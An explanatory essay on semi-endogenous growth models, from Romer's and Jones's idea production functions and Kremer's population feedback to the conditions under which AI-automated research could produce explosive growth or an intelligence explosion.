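# AI as Research Labor That Can Be Accumulated in Idea-Based Growth Models

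## What is a semi-endogenous growth model?

A semi-endogenous growth model is a model of an economy in which research drives long-run growth, but growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps rising. Economists call a quantity "endogenous" if the model explains it and "exogenous" if the model takes it as given. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology improves at a given rate, whereas in a semi-endogenous model people improve it by doing research. Growth is only "semi" endogenous because the number of researchers ultimately depends on population, whose growth the model takes as given.

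The economist Charles Jones gave the model its usual form in 1995. Its central result is that growth in income per person depends on population growth. According to Jones's *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had both derived this result in the 1960s, and Nordhaus thought it "peculiar."

Much recent work on AI and growth uses the same equations because they show explicitly where the number of human researchers enters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies Jones's equation to progress in AI software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI efficiency gains as the counterpart of population growth for automated researchers.

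### Ideas and objects

Objects and labor are rival, which means that only one person can use a given hammer or hour of work at a time. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code for a spreadsheet. Giving each of a million workers a computer takes a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet code once for all of them to use it.

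Human skill is limited in the way physical objects are. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) uses the ability to add as an example. A person who can add can be in only one place at a time, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when the person dies. By contrast, a design for a machine can still be used after its inventor dies, and anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

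To show what happens when production expands, Romer describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, the firm makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer mistakenly writes trillions.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output to 4 million megabytes without a second design. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design instead of 10,000, and had come up with a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would yield 200,000 of those drives, or 6 million megabytes, three times the original output.

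Economists call this increasing returns to scale. A standard formula for a whole economy has the same property:

Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labor, A is the stock of ideas, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often about one third. Doubling capital and labor doubles output. If α is one third, doubling the stock of ideas as well multiplies output by about 3.2.

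Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per head. If a population doubles and its stock of machines does not, each worker has half as many machines but can still use all the ideas. If the larger population also discovers more ideas, everyone's income rises.

### The idea production function

The model needs one more equation, for how fast new ideas appear:

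growth of A = ν · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is a proportional rate, so a value of 0.02 means technology improves by 2 percent a year. A is again the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, measured by its effect on productivity.

ν (the Greek letter nu) is a constant that sets the scale. It converts a given amount of research into a given amount of progress, and its size depends on the units in which one counts researchers and technology. A higher ν means a higher level of technology at every date. It turns out to have no influence on the long-run growth rate.

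R is research input. In the simplest version it is the number of researchers, and in richer versions economists adjust that number for education. Adding researchers up is a strong simplification. Tadepalli points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. It measures how much faster ideas come when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.75 they make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate what others are doing or get in each other's way. Economists usually assume a value of 1 or less, though nothing in the mathematics forbids a higher one, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive.

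β (beta) measures how strongly progress already made slows further progress. Two opposing effects go into it. Earlier discoveries help later researchers, who start from calculus and computers instead of from nothing. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first, and Jones likens this to a pond in which each fish is harder to catch than the last. Suppose technology doubles while the number of researchers stays the same:

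- At β = 0.5, researchers add about 1.4 times as much to the stock of ideas each year as before. The stock is twice as large, however, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 30 percent.
- At β = 1, they add the same amount each year, and the growth rate halves.
- At β = 3, they add a quarter as much, and the growth rate falls to an eighth.

If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find in the sense that the same research effort yields a lower growth rate as knowledge accumulates, even where past knowledge helps each researcher produce more new ideas. Older papers write the equation for the absolute number of new ideas and use the symbol φ (phi), which equals 1 − β.

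### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

Romer's 1990 model is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate is ν · R. A constant research workforce (which Romer measures in human capital, roughly years of education and training) produces constant growth forever, and doubling that workforce doubles the growth rate. A government that permanently moved more people into research would therefore permanently raise the growth rate.

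Romer acknowledged that his model depends heavily on β being exactly zero. In this specification, he wrote, "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He chose it because it made the algebra tractable and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He said that whether they were running out was an empirical question.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested whether growth is proportional to research effort, as Romer's equation implies. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s, and in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Under Romer's equation, a country that started with 2 percent growth and increased its research workforce fivefold should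 end up with 10 percent growth.

Productivity growth instead showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany over these decades, and it fell in France and Japan. American growth was also steady over a longer period, with income per person rising by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. When Jones extended the trend line from the first period to 1987, it missed actual income per person by only about 5 percent.

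This conclusion faces three objections. First, growth rates are noisy. Jones's confidence interval for the change in growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is wide, running from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, but a rise from 2 to 10 percent would have been eight points, far outside it. Second, ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit. Jones replied that research effort had risen steeply in all four countries he examined, so treating them as one economy doesn't change the result. Third, some other force might have reduced growth by just as much as research increased it. To cancel an exponential rise in research effort, that force would also have to grow exponentially, and Jones considered this explanation ad hoc.

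His remedy kept Romer's account of why firms do research but dropped the assumption that β is zero. When β is above zero, growth can stay steady while research effort rises, because the additional researchers offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### The steady growth rate

The equation determines how fast technology can grow in the long run. To find this rate, economists look for a balanced growth path, on which technology grows at a constant rate.

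1. If the growth rate on the left side is constant, then the right side, ν · R^λ · A^(−β), must be constant too.
2. ν never changes. So whatever R^λ gains in a year, A^(−β) must lose.
3. A quantity raised to a power grows at that power times its own growth rate. R^λ therefore grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology.
4. The two must cancel, so β × (growth of A) = λ × (growth of R). Dividing by β gives growth of A = (λ/β) × (growth of R).

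The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of the number of researchers. The economy tends toward this path because technology grows faster than its long-run rate when it is behind the path, where ideas are still relatively easy to find, and slower when it is ahead.

If λ = 1 and β = 3, then r = 1/3, which is close to Jones's estimate from data for the whole American economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 4 percent a year for the growth of research effort, rounding down an estimate of 4.3 percent for 1930–2015. Technology then grows by a third of 4 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year.

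A one-time doubling of the research workforce works differently. Along the balanced path the level of technology is proportional to R^r, so twice as many researchers eventually means a level of technology 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as high as it would otherwise have been. That is a gain of 26 percent. The long-run growth rate stays at 1.3 percent, since it depends on how fast the number of researchers grows and not on how many there are. Solving the equation for this case shows the path between the two. The workforce doubles in year 0 and then goes on growing by 4 percent a year as before:

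| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology per year | Lead over the path without the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 23% |
| 100 | 1.35% | 25.6% |

The boost to growth is temporary, but it takes decades to fade. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. Research subsidies, the usual example, permanently raise growth in Romer's model but in the long run raise only the level of income in Jones's. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) builds a semi-endogenous version of Solow's model and gets the same result. Population growth determines long-run growth in that model, while saving and the share of resources going to research mainly affect levels.

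If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would still advance, but more and more slowly. In the example, growth would fall from 1.3 percent to about 0.7 percent after 25 years and to under 0.3 percent after a century.

Population ultimately limits R. A society can move a larger share of its people into research, but the share cannot exceed one. It can also educate its researchers better, but Jones doubts that rising quality could substitute for rising numbers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher, say, 5 percent more productive, then twenty years of schooling raise every generation's productivity by the same fixed amount. For quality to grow indefinitely, a student whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

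These limits can take a long time to take effect. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better allocation of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people doing research, all of which must eventually level off. The model's long-run growth rate is therefore a poor guide to growth in any particular half-century.

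### How easily one input replaces another

The basic equation counts research input as a single total. Once machines do some of the research, it matters how well their work can replace human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) defines σ as the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero because each frame needs exactly two wheels, however cheap wheels become.

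The usual formula for two inputs, here machine work M and human work H with equal weights, is

output = [½ · M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the square root of M · H replaces it. The table starts with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output, and then increases only the machine work.

| Machine work | Human work | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
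|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

When σ is 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however much machine work there is, because scarce human work limits it. When σ is 1, output has no ceiling, and each additional 1 percent of machine work raises it by half a percent at any scale. But production still stops if there is no human work. When σ is above 1, production can continue with either input alone, and abundant machine work alone yields nearly as much as the two together.

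The first row also shows why an economist who observes only small changes in the mix of inputs will have trouble telling a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2. The three cases look identical when the inputs are in balance, and even a tenfold increase in machine work separates them by little more than a factor of two. Yet these two values of σ have very different implications for an economy in which machine work grows ten-thousandfold.

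### Exponential, double-exponential and explosive growth

In these models, growth is explosive if its rate rises so quickly that the growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of AI progress tend to conflate the two. In the table below, three quantities start at 2 and reach 4 after ten years.

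| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 19 | 7.5 | 13 | 40 |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 30 | 16 | 256 | |
| 40 | 32 | 65,536 | |

The exponential quantity doubles every ten years. The double-exponential one squares itself every ten years, so its first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5.8 and the third 4.2. These times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, and the quantity is finite at every date. The explosive quantity's doubling time halves with each doubling, from 10 years to 5 to 2.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years and the quantity reaches infinity by then. Trammell and Korinek call a growth rate that rises without bound a "Type I" growth explosion, and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date "Type II."

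Trammell and Korinek expect land, energy or some other limit to constrain growth before it becomes infinite. Ord compares the infinite value to a singularity in physics, which shows that the model must have broken down by that point and that some force outside it has taken over. Until the model breaks down, the explosive curve may still describe events better than an exponential would, over a very large range of technology.

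The idea production function can produce all three kinds of growth. When β = 0, a constant number of researchers gives exponential growth. If the number of researchers instead grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and technology follows a double-exponential path. When β is below zero, each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier, so even a constant number of researchers produces an explosion; the explosive column shows the case of β = −1. When β is above zero, a constant number of researchers gives less than exponential growth, and an exponentially growing number gives exponential growth. An explosion then requires research input to grow faster than exponentially, which could happen if better technology led to more researchers.

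## Why has humanity's own cycle of ideas and people not led to an explosion?

People have always used ideas to get better at having ideas. Writing, universities and computers all grew out of earlier discoveries and made later researchers more productive. A skeptic can call this recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts growth in income per person at the frontier (the countries with the highest incomes and best technology) at about 2 percent a year for the last 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. If better tools and schools haven't made growth explode in that time, the skeptic concludes, AI is unlikely to do so either.

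Forecasters tend to expect this record to continue. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the organizers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates. Over a longer period, growth has accelerated. By Davidson's figures, world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. A growth model has to explain both this acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

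### How ideas once became people

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply stops it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with the nonrivalry of ideas to get a loop between ideas and population. The steps below assume that land's share of output is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate.

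1. Ideas raise food output. Output is A · P^(2/3), where A is technology, P is population and the amount of land never changes. Doubling the population alone raises output by only 59 percent, which leaves each person with about a fifth less.
2. Output raises population. Above a certain income people's numbers grow, and below it they shrink, so income per person keeps returning to that level. Since income per person is A / P^(1/3), a doubling of technology ends up supporting eight times as many people, each no richer than before.
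3. Population raises ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at the rate ν · P. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, and with everybody counted as a researcher.
4. By step 2, population grows three times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is 3 · ν · P. A population that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

This kind of explosive growth is possible because labor is an accumulable input, meaning that people can increase its stock by reinvesting output. According to Davidson, labor, capital and technology were all accumulable for most of the last 10,000 years.

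Kremer tested step 4 on estimates of world population going back a million years. In the best-fitting straight line through his 37 periods, annual population growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, and the line passes almost exactly through the origin. The last column of the table below applies that slope to a selection of his dates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year until the next estimate | Growth implied by the slope |
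|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The match is poor before the common era, when population mostly grew faster than the slope implies. Kremer suggests this was because people were still settling new land. Recent centuries also dominate a simple fit like this because their growth rates are much larger. But population growth was already speeding up before industrialization. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600.

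Kremer rejects the possibility that technology accelerated by itself and population merely followed. If population had no effect on ideas, β would have to be about −3 to match the data, so that each doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth did not rise nearly that much.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

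Kremer's second test compares regions rather than periods. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The regions had similar technology when they were cut off, and could no longer share ideas. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and hence more people, should have advanced faster.

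| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The more land a region had, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the five regions would have had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order.

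That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A larger landmass also has more climates and more species to domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from that of having more inventors. The model predicts magnitudes less well than ranks. When Kremer set research productivity to match the Old World's density, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual number. That productivity was also more than six times what his world population data imply. Kremer attributes these gaps to poor data and differences in land quality, among other things, but acknowledges that the equations may be too simple.

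### How good are the data?

Kremer's population estimates for dates before 200 BCE come from archaeology and anthropology. He argues that random errors in them would hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, not create it, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes growth to the next date look too high. He worried more that the compilers might have used a theory to fill gaps in the data. As far as he could tell, though, they thought population jumped after major inventions and then leveled off, which would have worked against his result.

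Several data sets show the same curve, but they share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces much of the data before 1500 to an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which is also Kremer's main source. DeLong (1998) built a widely used series of world output from Kremer's population figures and from income estimates that begin only in 1820, so its earlier figures depend heavily on population and on assumptions about income.

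*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a more careful statistical model to world output since 10,000 BCE. The model includes random shocks, so a plague or war can delay later growth by centuries. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. Most of the historical data fall near the middle of the model's predicted range. Projected forward, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a probability of about 10^(−69) that no explosion ever comes.

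That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right and stays right. Roodman doesn't treat it as a forecast. He notes that infinite output contradicts physics, and he presents the exercise as an outside view to weigh against more detailed knowledge of the present. Other curves fit the same history. Roodman reports that in 2000 Robin Hanson modeled world output as a sum of exponentials, with foraging, farming and industry each growing at its own steady rate. In that model, growth changed speed abruptly a few times, which is much weaker evidence on whether it was feeding on itself. It is well established that growth sped up over ten thousand years, but not how smoothly it did so.

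### The loop breaks

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an explosive curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster expected some limit to intervene, according to Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him and wrote *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*. The curve's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put world population at about 8.3 billion a month before the date. At that size, Kremer's slope would imply growth of more than 4 percent a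 year, but Roodman put the actual rate at 1 percent in 2020.

People had started having fewer children. This was the second phase of what demographers call the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first, so population grows very fast, and birth rates fall later. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on the history blog ACOUP, objects that Malthus was writing in Britain during the first phase and mistook it for a general law. This counts against step 2 as a permanent rule, but Kremer needs it to hold only in poor societies, where the studies he cites found that population grew faster when incomes rose.

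His fuller model also explains why the rule stopped holding. To keep income per person constant, population must grow three times as fast as technology. Technology grows faster as population rises, so the population growth needed to hold income constant keeps rising too. But people can have and raise children only so fast. Once the required growth exceeds that limit, income per person rises, and richer parents have fewer children, because higher wages make their time more expensive and because they invest more in each child's education. The loop therefore ends because of the income growth it produces, without famine or any other disaster.

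According to Davidson, more output stopped leading to more people at the frontier in about 1880. The change came later elsewhere, which is why world population growth did not peak until the 1960s. After the change, output could still be reinvested in machines and technology, but those two alone did not bring increasing returns. If a factory keeps adding machines without adding workers, the workers eventually cannot run any more of them, and further machines produce little.

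### What better tools and schools do

A computer lets a chemist screen more molecules, but there is still only one chemist, who reads and thinks no faster. The value of β already reflects the computer's help. If β is 3 even with all the instruments that science has invented, those instruments have not fully offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. To change the outcome, a tool would have to do the researcher's work and so add to R, the research input.

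Schooling adds to research input, but Jones argues that it cannot keep raising that input forever. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of schooling, and those born in the 1970s got almost 14. Later cohorts have not exceeded that.

The demographic transition leaves a puzzle of its own. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. If people are the source of ideas, why did growth not slow down? Jones's answer is that other sources filled the gap. He divides the roughly 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s as follows:

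| Source | Percentage points per year | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Lives are finite |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | Nothing is left to reallocate |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| A growing population | 0.3 | Population stops growing |

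Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some entries are better supported than others. The figure for schooling assumes that education rose by almost one year per decade and that each year raises a worker's productivity by at least 5 percent. The figure for better use of talent is based largely on one estimate of the gains from reduced discrimination against women and Black Americans. The last two rows split the remaining growth. Jones assumes that the returns to research, r, are one third and that the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, so he attributes 0.3 points to population and the other 0.7 to the rising share of researchers. If he had assumed an r of one half, the two would be equal.

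The general pattern holds regardless of that split. Once the other sources level off, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain. Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Adding China and Russia removes most of this slowdown. Plenty of talent also remains to be found, since fewer than 10 million people worldwide work as full-time researchers. Jones calculates that tripling their number would eventually raise incomes by 44 percent.

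### If the population shrinks

Jones's more serious warning is about negative population growth. A stable population requires an average of about 2.1 children per woman, and by his figures high-income countries averaged 1.7 between 2015 and 2020. *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026) reports that the worldwide average has since dropped to about 2.2, and that the United Nations projects it will fall below replacement around 2050. The drop below replacement may already have happened, since IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) describes an analysis that found it likely for 2026.

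If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage η (eta) each year, the idea production function has a striking solution. Technology never rises above

A₀ · (1 + β · g / (λ · η))^(1/β)

where A₀ is its present level and g its present growth rate. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year and the number of researchers begins to fall by 1 percent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology will only ever improve by another 59 percent. Even Romer's assumption of β = 0 doesn't prevent stagnation, though in that case technology reaches 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario, in which living standards stop rising while the population dwindles toward zero. A rising share of researchers could postpone it but not for good.

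### Is steady growth evidence against an explosion?

For most of the last 150 years, an essential part of the cycle was missing at the frontier, because more output did not produce more people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the same idea-based models predict no acceleration after 1880, yet allow faster-than-exponential growth if output once again raises population. Because these models predict steady growth without that link, the skeptic can't treat the period as a test of what would happen if it were restored.

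This is a good reply, but it relies on an explanation that economists worked out after they knew the facts. The break happened only once, and the evidence for what came before it is the weakest in the argument. Anyone who distrusts the ancient population data has less reason to believe that restoring the loop would produce an explosion.

The record of steady growth also gives a reason to doubt explosive growth. The number of researchers kept rising after the loop between ideas and population broke. On Jones's accounting, American research input grew by about 3 percent a year, faster than world population has ever grown, because the share of people in research kept rising. Yet because of diminishing returns, ideas grew at a steady rate of only about 1 percent a year, and diminishing returns will apply to any new kind of researcher too.

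They may even be strong enough to have stopped the old loop from exploding. With diminishing returns included, Kremer's equations make the growth rate of population proportional to P^(λ − sβ), where s is land's share of output. Growth is explosive only if that exponent is above zero. With λ = 1, β = 3 and s = 1/3, it is exactly zero, and the loop yields nothing more than exponential growth. If farmers also reinvest in tools and animals, so that land's share is nearer to one tenth, the exponent is 0.7 and the loop explodes after all. (Both exponents are somewhat lower if technology multiplies only labor, as in Jones's accounting, but the second stays well above zero.)

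Kremer's own estimates of the exponent range from 0.9 to 1.4. Combining the historical pattern with modern growth, he got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which imply returns to research of 2, six times Jones's figure. Much of the gap arises because Kremer measures research input by population, which he takes to be growing by 1 percent a year in the modern period, while Jones uses the research workforce, which grew about three times as fast. Jones's measure is more relevant to research done by machines because it tracks the work they would take over.

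## What changes when research output can be turned into researchers?

An AI researcher consists of software and the chips that run it. The software is an idea, like the machine designs in Romer's model, and anyone can copy it at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that can do only one job at a time. People can add researchers by writing better software, so that each chip does more research, or by using the economy's output to buy more chips. Research labor can then be accumulated again, as it could when more food led to more people.

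In the simplest case, AI does all research with no human bottleneck. (The results can change a great deal if even a few essential tasks still need people.) Ideas still get harder to find, so growth explodes only if the feedback is stronger than these diminishing returns. The threshold differs between the software loop, in which ideas produce more researchers, and the spending loop, in which output buys them.

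### When better software makes more researchers

Suppose the number and quality of chips never change. Let H be this fixed amount of hardware and S the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research each chip does. If S doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so research input is R = S · H. These researchers work on software, so S also takes the place of A in the idea production function:

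growth of S = ν · (S · H)^λ · S^(−β)

Since ν and H are constant, this simplifies to

growth of S = constant · S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves, and software reaches infinity at a finite date. If the two are equal, software grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Because r is λ divided by β, the condition for an explosion is r > 1.

The threshold is 1 because each pass through the loop multiplies the number of doublings by r. In the long run, each doubling of research input doubles software r times, and with fixed chips, each doubling of software also doubles research input. If r is 1.5, one doubling of input leads to 1.5 doublings of software, which lead to another 2.25, with each step larger than the last. If r is 0.8, the steps shrink from 0.8 to 0.64 to 0.51.

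The table below shows the level of software for four values of r, with λ = 1 and a starting growth rate of 1 per year. If that rate stayed constant, software would become 2.7 times as efficient each year.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 11 | 27 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 64 | infinite |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | 729 | |
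| 5 | 26 | 148 | 47,000 | |
| 6 | 39 | 403 | infinite | |

At r = 1.5, λ − β is 1/3, so the growth rate doubles with each 8-fold gain in software. The first 8-fold gain takes 18 months, the second 9 months and the third 4.5 months, and software becomes infinite in the model after 3 years. At r = 1.2, λ − β is 1/6, so the growth rate doubles with each 64-fold gain, and software becomes infinite after 6 years. At r = 0.8, λ − β is −1/4, so the growth rate halves with each 16-fold gain. Software still improves without limit, but the first 16-fold gain takes 4 years, the second 8 years and the third 16 years.

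After one year the four cases are still close together and would be hard to tell apart with noisy data, but by the third year they are far apart.

In general, the explosion comes after 1 / ((λ − β) · starting growth rate) years. Hardware affects when the explosion comes, but not whether it does. With λ = 1, twice as many chips double the starting rate and halve the wait. The wait also depends on λ and β separately. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1/3, r is still 1.5, but the wait is 6 years instead of 3. Trammell and Korinek point out that the standard estimates give the ratio of λ to β without showing whether both are high or both are low. These estimates are therefore more useful for predicting whether an explosion would happen than when.

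Trammell and Korinek note that if the pool of possible technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without bound, which would push r below 1. But technology could advance a great deal before then. A thousandfold improvement in software takes 2.7 years at r = 1.5 and 18.5 years at r = 0.8.

For the American economy as a whole, r is about one third, far below the threshold. But returns to research vary widely between industries, so we can't infer from this figure whether r for software is also below the threshold.

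### Good's intelligence explosion as an equation

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turn this idea into an equation. (The last of the three is Charles Jones.) They separate cognitive tasks from physical ones and imagine an AI that works on its own productivity at cognitive tasks, C. In the notation used here,

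growth of C = C^(1 − β)

This is the software equation with λ = 1 and units that make the constant 1. Cognitive productivity becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below 1.

So a machine's ability to improve itself is not enough for Good's argument. In the r = 0.8 column above, AI improves itself forever, and every improvement makes it a better researcher, yet its growth rate keeps falling. An explosion requires each improvement to add more to research ability than to the difficulty of the next improvement. A skeptic who accepts recursive self-improvement can still deny that it would lead to an explosion, in which case the disagreement is about the size of β.

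Another objection, from Trammell and Korinek, is that research may depend not only on software and chips but also on information that only real economic activity generates. They suggest that AI models advanced quickly because developers found ways to use the stock of text on the internet, and that further advances may require records of what people learn at work. If so, even a huge number of AI researchers would eventually run short of this information. The input that limits progress would then grow with the economy's output instead of with S · H, so the software loop could not explode by itself.

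### When output buys more researchers

In the spending loop, AI researchers improve technology in general. Better technology raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in chips that run more AI researchers. Assuming that all research is automated and that a fixed number of people still work in production, Trammell and Korinek derive the condition for an explosion roughly as follows.

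1. Output is Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α). Technology A multiplies machines and people alike here, because that matches the way economists measured it for the estimate of β used below. Labor's share of production is 1 − α.
2. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows in proportion to output. Replacing Y with K in the first step and solving for K shows that K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With a labor share of 0.6, a doubling of technology raises the capital stock about 3.2-fold.
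3. If a constant share of that capital consists of chips for research, R is proportional to K. Putting this into the idea production function gives growth of A = constant · A^(λ/(1−α) − β).
4. Growth is explosive if the exponent is above zero, so λ/(1−α) must be larger than β. Multiplying both sides by labor's share gives the condition: β × labor's share < λ.

The usual estimate for the American economy comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites it as r = 0.32, which corresponds to β = 3.1 if λ is 1. With a labor share of 0.6, β times labor's share is 1.86, almost twice as large as λ, so the condition fails. Automating general research alone therefore does not produce an explosion while production still needs people.

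Dividing both sides by β simplifies the condition: r must be larger than labor's share of production. At 0.32, r is about half as large as it needs to be.

Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) presents a proof of this condition by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Jones had asked for it to replace a faulty proof in his paper with Aghion, which Trammell had already corrected at greater length. In the new proof, the strength of the feedback is called the "loop gain". When AI does all research, the loop gain equals r divided by labor's share, or 0.53 with these numbers. If technology improves by 1 percent, the capital stock and the number of AI researchers each eventually rise by 1.67 percent. The added researchers improve technology by a further 0.53 percent, which leads to another 0.28 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.1 percent. The loop therefore more than doubles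 the effect of any improvement, but the effect does not grow without limit. Depreciation slows the accumulation of capital but does not change the threshold.

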